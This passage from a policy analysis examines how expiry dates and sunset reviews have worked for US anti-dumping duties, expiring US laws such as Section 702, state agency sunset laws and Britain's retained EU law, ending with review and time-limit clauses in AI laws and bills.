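The more important ruling on appeal concerned causation. Mexico argued that a renewal requires the same causal link as a new duty, so the ITC would have to show that future dumping would cause the future injury. The Appellate Body rejected this in the WTO's *United States* (2005). Under Article 11.3, the authorities must clearly demonstrate that the expiry of the duty would be likely to lead to dumping and injury. The original investigation has already shown that the dumping caused the injury. If both would continue or return, it is reasonable to assume that the dumping would cause the injury again, and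 requiring a new finding of causation would turn the review into another original investigation.

Bown and Wauters call this an error, because under the agreement only injury caused by dumped imports matters. The cause of an industry's losses can change after the original investigation. Suppose dumped imports caused the valve makers' losses then, but most builders have since switched to plastic valves. If the duty ended, the foreign manufacturer might dump again and the domestic makers might well lose money, but the switch to plastic would be the cause. A reviewer who assumed that dumping was still the cause would renew a duty that could no longer help them.

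Bown and Wauters suspect that the ruling makes less difference in practice than it seems to. An authority that seriously examines whether expiry would lead to injury will have to separate out other causes anyway, such as a storm that destroys a domestic factory or the switch to plastic. The WTO Appellate Body also said that authorities would need "convincing evidence" to renew a duty where the dumping had stopped and the industry had recovered. But a less careful authority can use the ruling to avoid examining causes.

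Even a willing authority would find causation hard to forecast. In an original investigation, economists can use regression analysis to estimate how much of an industry's losses came from dumped imports and how much from other causes, such as energy prices or a strike. But data from the years under an order are a poor guide to what would follow its removal, because the number of competitors and buyers' response to prices would both change. A simulation can model the market without the duty, but someone has to guess how strongly buyers and producers would react. Bown and Wauters conclude that the duty should end where no meaningful forecast is possible. The default in Article 11.3 supports them on this point, since it implies that uncertainty should count against renewal.

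### Hot-rolled steel: one record, two forecasts

Careful people can also disagree about a forecast when they have the same information. In 2005 the six ITC commissioners reviewed US duties on hot-rolled steel, using the same record and the same legal test. Four found that injury would be likely to continue or recur, two disagreed, and the duties stayed in place.

Commissioners can split like that without any of them misreading the evidence. For injury to recur, imports would have to return in large enough quantities, their prices would have to be low enough to take sales or push down domestic prices, and the domestic industry would have to be weak enough to suffer significant harm as a result. Suppose one commissioner puts the probability of each step at 80 percent, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so injury is slightly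 more likely than not. A colleague who puts each step at 75 percent gets about 42 percent and votes to end the duty. Nobody can predict the behaviour of foreign steelmakers precisely enough to say which of them is right.

The numbers illustrate how much small differences in judgement can change the result. They are not estimates of what anyone thought in 2005, and commissioners do not normally multiply probabilities like this. In an original investigation, commissioners can disagree about the significance of a fall in profits, but they can look up how far profits fell. In a review, they also have to agree on figures for a hypothetical market without the duty.

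Because the duties continued, no one could observe what imports and prices would have been without them, and so could not tell whether the majority or the two dissenters had the better forecast. The next review would start with another five years of data from a market with the duties in place.

### When a measure removes the evidence for itself

All these cases raise the same problem. If a duty works, dumping stops, imports fall and the domestic industry recovers, as one would also expect if the duty were no longer needed. If it does not work, dumping and injury continue, and officials can take that as proof that things would be even worse without it. The Appellate Body accepted that either history could support renewal, but it demanded stronger evidence after a recovery.

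Evidence can help a reviewer only if it would look different depending on whether the duty was still needed. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking an exporter is as likely as not to dump again. Suppose also that imports stop in nine out of ten cases where the exporter would resume dumping, and in eight out of ten where it would not, because a high duty also keeps out fair traders. After learning that imports have stopped, the reviewer should put the odds of renewed dumping at nine to eight, a probability of about 53 percent. That is only three percentage points higher than before, yet under the bulletin the same fact would normally have decided the case.

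Even when a duty has stopped the dumping, a reviewer can find evidence of whether it would resume. The reviewer can look at what the exporter charges in countries that have no duty on its product, or whether it has unused factories that could supply the American market. The European Communities suggested both in the Japanese case. A valve manufacturer that charges 100 at home and everywhere else is less likely to resume dumping than one that charges 100 at home and 80 wherever it can. It also helps to know what originally caused the dumping, since an exchange rate or a glut of capacity can change for reasons unrelated to the duty. This evidence is imperfect, because other markets have different competitors and exporters may not share their figures, but it gives trade officials something to compare with the protected market. If no catastrophe occurred while a frontier AI rule was in force,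 regulators would likewise be unable to tell from that alone whether the rule was still needed.

The most direct way to learn whether a duty is still needed is to end it and see whether dumping returns. If it does, domestic producers have evidence for a new case. Each renewal postpones that experiment for another five years. Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how much damage renewed dumping could do before the government restored the duty.

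## How often duties have ended at review

In the first eleven years of American sunset reviews, about two reviews in five ended the order. In many of those cases, no domestic producer had asked to keep it. When a producer did ask, the order stayed in force about seven times in ten. In 2024, every order whose review reached a decision on injury stayed in force.

### The first American reviews

The first American reviews covered the backlog of orders from before 1995. Moore counted the results for the 306 anti-dumping orders that came up for review from 1998 through 2002. In 75 cases no domestic producer wanted to keep the order, so Commerce revoked it. Domestic producers sought to keep the other 231, and 172 of those, or 74 percent, continued. The ITC ended the remaining 59 by finding that injury was unlikely to return, and Commerce ended none of the 231.

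Ikenson's count for the Cato Institute covers July 1998 to May 2005. It overlaps heavily with Moore's, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other. In all 255 contested reviews Ikenson counted, Commerce found that dumping would be likely to continue or recur. The ITC found that injury would be likely to continue or recur in 194 of them.

| Anti-dumping orders | Reviewed | No producer asked to keep the order | Contested | Contested and kept |
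|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, all orders | 306 | 75 | 231 | 172 (74%) |
| Moore, orders from before 1995 | 262 | 63 | 199 | 142 (71%) |
| Moore, orders since 1995 | 44 | 12 | 32 | 30 (94%) |
| Ikenson, all orders | 335 | 80 | 255 | 194 (76%) |

If Moore and Ikenson used the same definitions, Ikenson's longer period added 24 contested reviews. Only two of those ended the order.

Of the 134 orders that ended in Moore's sample, 75 ended by default and 59 ended because of the renewal test. The 75 required no forecast, and a government would have removed them all just by asking producers every five years whether they still wanted the duty. Only the ITC's half of the renewal test made any difference. Anyone using sunset reviews as a model for AI rules should therefore judge the default and the test separately.

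Producers gave up older and newer orders at similar rates, 24 and 27 percent. But when they contested a review, the ITC ended 29 percent of the older orders and only 6 percent of the newer ones. Moore concluded that renewal had become almost automatic and that the United States was following the letter of the WTO rule but not its spirit. However, the 6 percent is only two orders out of 32, and later figures are less extreme.

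### How often exporters took part

Exporters seldom gave Commerce enough information for a full review. Commerce expedited 207 of the 231 contested reviews in Moore's sample, or 90 percent, while the ITC expedited only 62, or 27 percent. Moore infers that exporters saw almost no point in paying lawyers to argue before Commerce but thought they had a chance at the ITC. The ITC's low rate probably makes exporters' participation there look higher than it was, because the commissioners can order a full review even when few exporters respond.

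The ITC ended 51 of the 145 older orders that received a full review, or 35 percent. Among the orders issued since 1995, it ended only 2 of 24.

Moore also used a probit model to estimate how different factors affected the probability that an order continued. An expedited ITC review made renewal significantly more likely. An expedited Commerce review made no measurable difference, as one would expect, since Commerce always gave the same answer. In a separate analysis of 102 contested orders from 1990 to mid-1997, Moore found that even an expedited ITC review had no clear effect. But 90 of those orders continued, which left only 12 endings to estimate from.

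Results also varied by country. Producers contested 36 reviews of orders on Chinese goods, and the ITC ended one of those orders. It ended 10 of 31 contested orders on Japanese goods, all of them dating from before 1990. The ITC had expedited half of the Chinese reviews and about a quarter of the Japanese ones, so participation may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Chinese orders were still more likely to continue after Moore controlled for participation, industry and timing.

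### The official count to 2009

The USITC's official tally, *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2009), covers 712 reviews opened between July 1998 and August 2009. Unlike Moore's and Ikenson's figures, it includes anti-subsidy orders. Commerce had revoked 130 orders because no domestic party responded. The next table shows the outcomes of the contested reviews that the USITC had decided by 24 August 2009.

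| Orders under review | Ended after an expedited ITC review | Ended after a full ITC review |
|---|---|---|
| From before 1995, first review | 3 of 51 | 64 of 179 |
| From before 1995, second review | 2 of 38 | 39 of 84 |
| Issued since 1995 | 0 of 33 | 38 of 157 |
| All | 5 of 122 (4%) | 141 of 420 (34%) |

Across expedited and full reviews, the ITC ended 20 percent of the orders issued since 1995, compared with 29 percent of older orders at their first review and 6 percent in Moore's small sample. At the second review, it ended 34 percent of the older orders that had survived the first. At least until 2009, then, the ITC renewed most orders but ended a substantial share.

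These percentages treat each order as a separate decision, but the ITC normally reviews orders on the same product from several countries as a group. A judgement that the American industry has recovered can end all of them at once. In the full reviews, the ITC ended every order in 22 groups and kept at least one order in 81.

The tally also records nine reviews in which Commerce found that dumping or subsidies were unlikely to return. Three were in the first round, which falls within the period for which Ikenson counted no such findings about dumping. If both counts are right, those three must have concerned subsidies. Even including all nine, Commerce almost never ended a contested order.

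### Canada, the EU and newer users

Ikenson compares the American record with reviews opened in Canada and the EU between 1998 and 2004. Canada revoked 40 of 85 orders (47 percent), and the EU revoked 36 of 82 (44 percent). In the United States, the ITC ended 24 percent of contested orders over roughly the same period.

The comparison with the EU probably understates the difference. European producers normally need evidence to get a review opened, so the 82 reviews should include few hopeless requests or duties that no producer defended. The EU still ended almost twice as large a share as the United States did, perhaps partly because the European Commission can also let a duty expire in the wider interest of the Union.

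The Canadian comparison is less certain, because Ikenson does not say whether the 85 orders include any that producers had stopped defending. If they do, the comparable American figure is 141 endings out of 335 reviews, or 42 percent, and most of the gap between the two countries disappears.

Better evidence exists on what the EU does with duties before they expire. *The First Review of EU Antidumping Reviews* (Nita and Zanardi, 2013) covers the reviews completed by the end of 2011 for investigations opened between 1980 and 2009, except expiry reviews, which can extend a duty but not change its rate. Most of the reviews it covers were interim reviews, in which the Commission can raise, lower or remove a duty.

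Almost 65 percent of the firms in interim reviews got a lower duty, sometimes zero, and almost 20 percent got a higher one. On average, the reviews cut duties by about 41 percent, to about 10 percent. The direction of the change depended partly on who requested the review. When European producers did, 43 percent of the firms ended up with a higher duty, compared with 13 percent when foreign producers did.

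Parties ask for interim reviews when they expect a change, so the duties nobody reviewed may have needed less correction. Still, the results suggest that a rate can go out of date well within five years. American sunset reviews, which normally reuse published margins, seldom detect such changes.

The broadest evidence comes from *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, for which de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur (2007) built a worldwide database of anti-dumping measures and examined revocations from 1979 to 2005. They estimated the propensity to revoke at five years, which is roughly the share of five-year-old measures that governments ended. This propensity rose from between 0 and 2 percent before the WTO agreement to 45 percent afterwards. Measures covered by the agreement also had shorter lives on average.

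That is a large change, but the agreement may not have caused all of it. De Melo and colleagues compared how the lifetimes of different measures changed and concluded that compliance was at least partly voluntary, meaning that some governments may have ended duties the agreement would have let them keep. Much of the change came from small and new users of anti-dumping law, while large, long-standing users changed less.

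Some large users had less to change, including the EU, which had applied a five-year limit since 1984. The United States had no such limit before the WTO rule. By the end of 2002, reviews had ended 120 of the 262 pre-1995 American orders in Moore's sample, or 46 percent, including some that had lasted more than twenty years. The WTO rule seems to have done more to clear the American backlog than to stop new orders from lasting more than five years.

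### The record since 2024

In the latest American figures, hardly any duties ended at review. The USITC's annual trade report for 2024 records 78 completed reviews of anti-dumping and anti-subsidy orders. No vote was negative, so all 78 orders continued. The agency terminated six other reviews before reaching a decision. That year Commerce issued 39 new anti-dumping orders and 13 new anti-subsidy orders, so the total in force must have grown unless many orders ended in some other way.

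The USITC also renewed several orders in 2026. In May it renewed those on solar products from China and Taiwan (USITC, 2026). On 21 October it renewed the order on diamond sawblades from China (USITC, 2026), and two weeks later it renewed those on steel grating from China (USITC, 2026). In November, much as with steel nails, it renewed the orders on welded line pipe from South Korea and Turkey. Exporters' responses were inadequate, the review was expedited, and all six commissioners voted to renew (USITC, 2026).

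In February, the ITC closed a review on a type of plastic sheet without voting on whether injury would return (USITC, *Polyethylene Terephthalate (PET) Sheet From South Korea; Termination of Five-Year Review*, 2026). Commerce had extended all its deadlines by 47 days because of the 2025 government shutdown, according to the same notice.

Some orders are now more than twenty years old. The USITC has renewed duties on steel wire rod from Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Moldova, and Trinidad and Tobago in an expedited fourth five-year review. The United States imposed duties on steel reinforcing bar from eight countries in September 2001. Seven of those orders were still in force in November 2023, when another review began (Commerce Department, 2024). Commerce had revoked the eighth, on South Korea, in 2007.

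### A biased test or a lasting need?

High renewal rates could mean that the test is biased towards keeping duties. They could also mean that producers have already given up the duties they no longer need, so that most duties reaching a contested review should continue.

The renewal rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are biased toward renewal. If producers contest 100 reviews and 75 of the duties are still needed, a perfect reviewer renews exactly those 75. If only 50 are still needed, a biased reviewer who renews all of them and half of the other 50 also renews 75.

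Ikenson believes the test is biased. Ikenson finds it implausible that more than three-quarters of the industries defending their duties would suffer material injury without them. Ikenson also argues that asking commissioners to speculate about the future gives too much influence to their preconceptions and to political pressure.

Commerce's record is the best evidence for this view. It reached the same conclusion in all 255 contested cases, so it is probably not distinguishing exporters that would dump from those that wouldn't. The strict policy bulletin and the exporters' absence make the record less surprising, but they don't show that every exporter would have dumped. The EU's higher revocation rate is weaker evidence of bias, because the EU's industries and foreign suppliers differ from the American ones.

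The idea that the remaining duties are still needed also has some support. In Moore's sample, producers had already abandoned about a quarter of the orders. The ITC then ended about a third of those it examined in full reviews up to 2009, so it evidently distinguished between cases. But a producer's wish to keep a duty is a poor measure of need, because the duty may also benefit the producer by keeping out foreign competitors that would charge a fair price. Defending an order initially requires little more than a short notice, so even a modest gain can make it worthwhile.

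The gap between expedited and full ITC reviews has two possible explanations. Exporters who stay away may lose cases they could have won, because commissioners hear mostly from the domestic industry. Or exporters may know which cases are hopeless and save their money. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to study exporters who took part or stayed away for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case, such as a sudden change in legal costs.

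Bias is the more convincing explanation for Commerce. The older figures don't settle the question for the ITC, and its renewal of every duty it reviewed in 2024 is hard to interpret without knowing how many exporters took part.

A more direct approach would be to track whether injury returns after orders end. The most informative cases would be orders that the ITC ended by a narrow vote. Suppose it ends 100 orders, each with an estimated 45 percent chance that injury will return. If its estimates are sound, injury should return in about 45 cases. If injury returns in only five, the ITC has been overestimating the danger and has probably renewed other duties that it could safely have ended. A rate well above 45 percent would suggest that it has been underestimating the danger.

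Chen and Steinbach (2025), in *The Enforcement and Revocation Dynamics of Five-Year Reviews in Agricultural Trade*, matched American sunset reviews with monthly imports of farm and food products from 1998 to 2019, and compared products and countries under orders with others. The decision to revoke or continue an order had no detectable effect by itself on how much the United States imported from the countries concerned. But when they accounted for the size of the duty removed, they found that imports from those countries rose by about 16 percent in value and 34 percent in quantity, while prices fell by about 30 percent.

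These results are hard to reconcile. Chen and Steinbach also found no clear change when they tracked imports for a year before and a year after each decision. They suggest that exporters who have left the American market may not return immediately, because restarting trade is costly. If so, a year may be too short to see the full effect. Their analysis also pools all farm and food products, and they acknowledge that the effects may differ by product.

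To establish that dumping had returned, one would need the exporters' home prices and the domestic producers' accounts, even if imports had clearly risen. And because the ITC chose which contested orders to end, what happened afterward might be a poor guide to the orders it kept.

Researchers could partly get around that problem by comparing countries. If the EU ended a duty on a foreign steelmaker while the United States renewed its own duty on the same firm, the firm's later prices in Europe would be evidence of how it might have priced in the United States without the duty. The reinforcing-bar orders allow a similar comparison within one market, between South Korean mills after 2007 and the mills still under duties. Both comparisons would be imperfect, since the authorities may have ended those duties because the exporters had become less likely to dump.

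An experiment would give the clearest evidence of whether reviewers renew too many duties. A government could end some contested duties at random and record prices, imports and producers' profits for several years, using Ikenson's fast procedure to restore any duty whose removal caused harm. The high renewal rate would look justified if injury returned in most cases. If injury seldom returned, the government would know that its reviewers had been renewing unnecessary duties.

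## What expiry dates have done in other laws

Expiry dates have forced trade officials to decide whether to keep a duty, but only sometimes to examine it closely. The officials must also make a finding before they can renew a duty. Most expiring laws outside trade have no such requirement, so they are a better guide to what a deadline does by itself.

### The theory of temporary laws

In the standard account, *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters a lot in practice because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it, while opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal.

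Gersen argues that temporary laws are most useful when legislators are unsure what to do, because they can act now and decide again once they know more. Suppose a legislature thinks a new rule has a 60 percent chance of being good. A good rule produces 10 units of benefit a year, and a bad one does 10 units of harm. Over ten years, a permanent rule that nobody repeals has an expected value of 20. If the rule instead expires after five years, and the legislature has learned by then whether it is good and renews it only if so, the expected value doubles to 40.

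The gain depends on what legislators do at the deadline. If they renew the rule without reviewing it, its value is 20 again. If they cannot agree and the rule ends whether it is good or bad, its value is 10, so a permanent rule would have been better. A legislature that reliably repealed bad permanent laws after five years would get the full 40 without an expiry date.

Gersen sees two other advantages. People tend to overestimate a danger they have just noticed, and politicians are often under too much pressure to wait. An expiry date lets them respond at once and reconsider when the alarm has faded. Companies that know more than legislators also have a stronger reason to be honest if they must come back for a renewal, when legislators can punish them for misleading claims.

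All this assumes that legislators do reconsider. Alexander Hamilton assumed it in the *Federalist Papers* when he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that Congress would have to debate the army at least that often, and that the opposition would use the debate to warn the public of any abuse. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may give a law less thought because it is temporary, in which case better information does little good. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing in a reply called *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

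### Seven deadlines in Congress

When a law reaches its expiry date, a legislature can revise it after studying it, renew it without much study, deliberately let it expire, or see it lapse because nobody can assemble a majority. Four American laws illustrate all four outcomes. Congress could renew each of them by passing an ordinary act, without finding that the law was still needed.

| Law and deadline | Term that was ending | What Congress did | Kind of outcome |
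|---|---|---|---|
| Independent counsel law, 1999 | 5 years | Held hearings and did not renew | Lapsed on purpose |
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | 10 years | Did not renew | Lapsed on purpose, at least in the House |
| Section 702 (surveillance), 2024 | 6 years, plus a short extension | Renewed with 56 changes | Revised after study |
| Cyber information-sharing law, 2025 | About 10 years | Let it lapse during a government shutdown | Lapsed through deadlock |
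| Section 702, April 2026 | 2 years | Extended it twice, for a few weeks in all | Renewed without study |
| Section 702, June 2026 | About six weeks | Failed to pass a renewal | Lapsed through deadlock |
| Cyber information-sharing law, September 2026 | Months | Extended it in a stopgap funding bill | Renewed without study |

The table covers prominent laws, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is. Renewal without study is probably more common than it looks here. For example, Congress has repeatedly extended a package of temporary tax provisions, known as "extenders", since the late 1970s.

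### Section 702 and the 2024 revision

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also picked up messages that Americans exchanged with those targets, and the FBI could search these without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. It amended the law mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

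The 2024 renewal followed a real review. Hundreds of thousands of improper searches had come to light. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency with its own staff, both published reports on renewing the law. Congress then made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). Among other things, it required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for information about elected officials, candidates and journalists, and it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also widened the range of companies the government could order to help.

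The deadline prompted the review but may also have limited it. A proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. *FISA Section 702*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports a warrant requirement, attributes the defeat of reform amendments partly to the approaching expiry.

It is hard to tell what the 56 changes achieved. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that the changes had had "a dramatic effect". But more than half of the fall came before 2024, and many of the changes wrote into law what the FBI had already begun doing. Perhaps the bureau reformed early because the deadline was approaching, in which case the expiry date deserves some credit.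 The count also excludes searches agents made with a filtering tool, and nobody has data on how many of those broke the rules.

Congress had given itself two years to learn from the new version, but its members still disagreed about what had happened when that time was up. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the warrant requirement and against the whole bill in 2024. Two years later he said the changes had made "a huge difference", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, said there was no reliable information either way. Gersen's theory depends on better evidence arriving before the second vote, but in this case the count was kept by the FBI, whose own conduct was in question.

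### Deadlock over two security laws

In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 twice, first by ten days and then by about six weeks. The House had passed a three-year renewal the day before the second extension, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. After that announcement, Democrats opposed any extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). A House vote failed, and the law expired for the first time on 12 June.

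Six days earlier, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), they wanted the intelligence agencies to identify the targets they might lose without the law and other ways to collect the same intelligence. A renewal test would include a question close to this one. If the senators had asked it a year earlier, Congress could have had an answer before it voted.

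The lapse had little immediate effect because the law allows collection to continue until the current court approval runs out. A special court approves the surveillance procedures for up to a year at a time, and the Brennan Center calculates that the current approval will end on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). After that, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office, Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

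The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has had a similar history, though its substance has been less disputed. It protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It reached its expiry date in September 2025 and lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. It later lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has now set its expiry for 11 December 2026 in a temporary funding bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

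The White House and industry both want a long renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, says the renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, as Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Congress would then renew the law in a bill it has to pass for other reasons, as it did with the funding bill. This helps keep a law in force, but it gives members little reason to study it.

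Industry groups and federal officials had warned that companies would share less information during a lapse, as The IT Nerd noted in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). A short lapse is a weak test of that warning. In principle, companies that need the law's protection should report fewer threats while it is gone, but companies that expect Congress to restore it soon have little reason to change their habits.

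### Two laws that Congress let go

A deliberate lapse can look the same as deadlock, because in both cases Congress passes no renewal. The independent counsel law is a fairly clear example of a deliberate lapse. Congress passed it in 1978 with a five-year term, and it provided for prosecutors from outside the Justice Department to investigate senior officials. Congress renewed it several times, let it lapse in 1992 and revived it in 1994.

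By the next deadline, in 1999, Kenneth Starr had investigated President Clinton under the independent counsel law, and officials from both parties had been investigated under it. Starr and Attorney General Janet Reno both told Congress not to renew the law. Congress held hearings and let it expire. As the theory predicts, legislators had learned from experience and acted on it, although few of them would have needed a deadline to notice the law's problems.

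The ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, is harder to classify. In March 2004 the Senate voted to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September, as its opponents there wanted. To repeal a permanent ban, they would have needed the Senate as well, where a majority had just voted to keep the ban.

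### Reviews of whole agencies

American states made the most ambitious attempt to turn expiry into regular review. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws set end dates for state agencies or regulations, so that legislators would review them periodically and abolish those that nobody needed. Common Cause, a citizens' group, helped lead the campaign for the laws, which aimed to control a growing bureaucracy.

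Enthusiasm soon faded. The reviews took agencies and legislative committees a lot of time, and the benefits seemed small or uncertain. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Lyons and Freeman's study of Tennessee was more favourable. It found that the state's sunset law had led legislators to review agencies more.

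These two findings are compatible. A legislature can review an agency carefully and still keep it, with or without changes, so the number of agencies abolished is a poor measure of how careful the reviews were. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* says legislators can also use a review as a bargaining tool to reduce the executive's influence over state boards.

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with a permanent staff, reviews most agencies about once every twelve years. Before the legislature votes, the staff publish a report on the agency, and the commission holds a public hearing and recommends changes. The agency ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The end dates are staggered, so the staff review only some of the agencies at a time.

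Deadlock can still follow a careful review. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without extending several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. The commission's staff had reviewed the agencies, and hardly anyone wanted the state to stop licensing doctors. But Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held back the bill extending the agencies to get a special session on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature extended the agencies for two years.

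### Britain's mass expiry

After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept thousands of EU rules in its own law. A bill the government introduced in September 2022 would have ended most of them on 31 December 2023, about 15 months later, unless ministers acted to keep them. Officials had no complete list of these laws, and their public catalogue grew from about 2,400 in mid-2022 to more than 4,000 by the following spring.

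In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry date and replaced it with a list of about 600 laws to revoke. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, said departments had been concentrating on deciding which laws to preserve before the deadline when they should have been working on reform. The deadline had made them act, but mostly to keep laws from expiring by accident. With fifteen months to review thousands of laws, they could do little more than decide which to keep and which to drop.

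The government abolished its own deadline, which avoided both a mass lapse and a mass renewal. Legislatures can always remove an expiry date, as Congress did in 2006 when it made permanent most of the expiring provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Conditions for a real review

In the most careful reviews, staff studied the law before the deadline and published their findings. Texas has a permanent commission for this, and in 2023 Congress had reports from its own committee and the oversight board. British departments had staff but too many laws to review in the time available, and a ten-day extension is too short for any study.

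But Section 702 lapsed in 2026 because of a dispute over warrants and an argument about who should run the intelligence agencies, not because of a lack of study. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the oversight board, leaving it without a quorum, but its staff still produced a report, and the Justice Department's inspector general published another. Congress therefore had evidence, although it was incomplete. The lapse followed the same pattern as Texas in 2017 and the cyber law, with a legislator using a measure that most people wanted to keep as leverage for something else.

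None of these legislatures had to make a finding before renewing a law, but the surveillance court had to make one before renewing its approval of Section 702. That approval expired every year, and to get a new one the government had to show that its procedures complied with the statute and with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Section 702 thus combined a bare sunset in Congress with something much like conditional expiry in court.

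According to CyberScoop, the court objected to the FBI's filtering tools in its 2026 review, holding that using them to look for information on Americans counts as a search and is subject to the same restrictions. The judges ruled on this disputed practice before Congress's April deadline, when members agreed only to extend the law for ten days.

The comparison makes the court look somewhat better than it should. The judges had a narrower question than Congress, since they had to decide whether the procedures were lawful and did not have to forecast what would happen if the surveillance stopped. They also work mostly in secret and hear mainly from the government, so outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough they are. Still, they had to rule on the procedures themselves, and nobody could delay that ruling to win a concession on an unrelated bill.

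Anti-dumping reviews have the same protection against deadlock. The duty stays in force until the ITC's commissioners vote, and under US law a tied vote counts as a decision to keep it. But these rules also favour renewal and may have contributed to the high renewal rates.

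## Time limits in AI laws and bills

The frontier AI laws enacted so far have review clauses but no expiry date, so their rules continue whatever the reviewers conclude. The European Commission holds some of its powers under the EU's AI Act for five years at a time, but these renew automatically unless someone objects. American legislators proposed a simple sunset for frontier AI rules in June 2026 and a form of conditional expiry seven weeks later, but neither proposal is law.

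### Review clauses in enacted laws

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review it regularly. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole Act. It reports to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and can propose amendments. If it proposes none, or if Parliament and the Council cannot agree on them, every rule stays as it is.

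California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That review could identify an outdated threshold, but it covers only who must follow the rules. The department does not have to assess whether publishing a safety framework makes a catastrophe less likely, and the legislature can ignore the department's recommendations.

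New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes. None of the three laws has an expiry date, so the duties they impose would end only if a legislature repealed them or Congress overrode them.

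These reviews are too new to have a track record. The federal reviews in Frazier's example changed little, which is a poor precedent. Reviewing one definition each year is at least easier than judging whether a regulation still works, but it does not guarantee action. In April the Commission had still not committed to updating the EU's computing threshold.

### Powers that renew themselves

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 of the AI Act gives it this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before that term ends, so by around the start of November 2028. The power then renews for successive five-year terms unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the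 current term ends, which for the first term means by around the start of May 2029.

The Commission's power under Article 97 of the EU AI Act has a five-year term and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. This is called tacit renewal. An anti-dumping duty also has a five-year term, but it expires by default. A law with a bare sunset also expires by default, so either chamber of Congress can end it by doing nothing.

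The default makes sense because only the power to update the threshold would expire, and the threshold itself would remain in the Act. The EU would then need a full legislative amendment to change a number that critics already consider outdated, so expiry would make the rule less likely to stay current. Anyone adding time limits to a law therefore has to decide which parts should expire, because letting the power to revise a restriction expire can fix the restriction in place instead of ending it.

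### Three years for everything

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It would also require developers of frontier models to meet transparency rules and undergo audits by licensed independent organisations, and it would displace state laws on the development of AI models.

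The testing centre, the developers' duties and the preemption of state law would all end after three years unless Congress reauthorized them. Press coverage concentrated on the preemption, which appeared in the headlines of both Roll Call's article and Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

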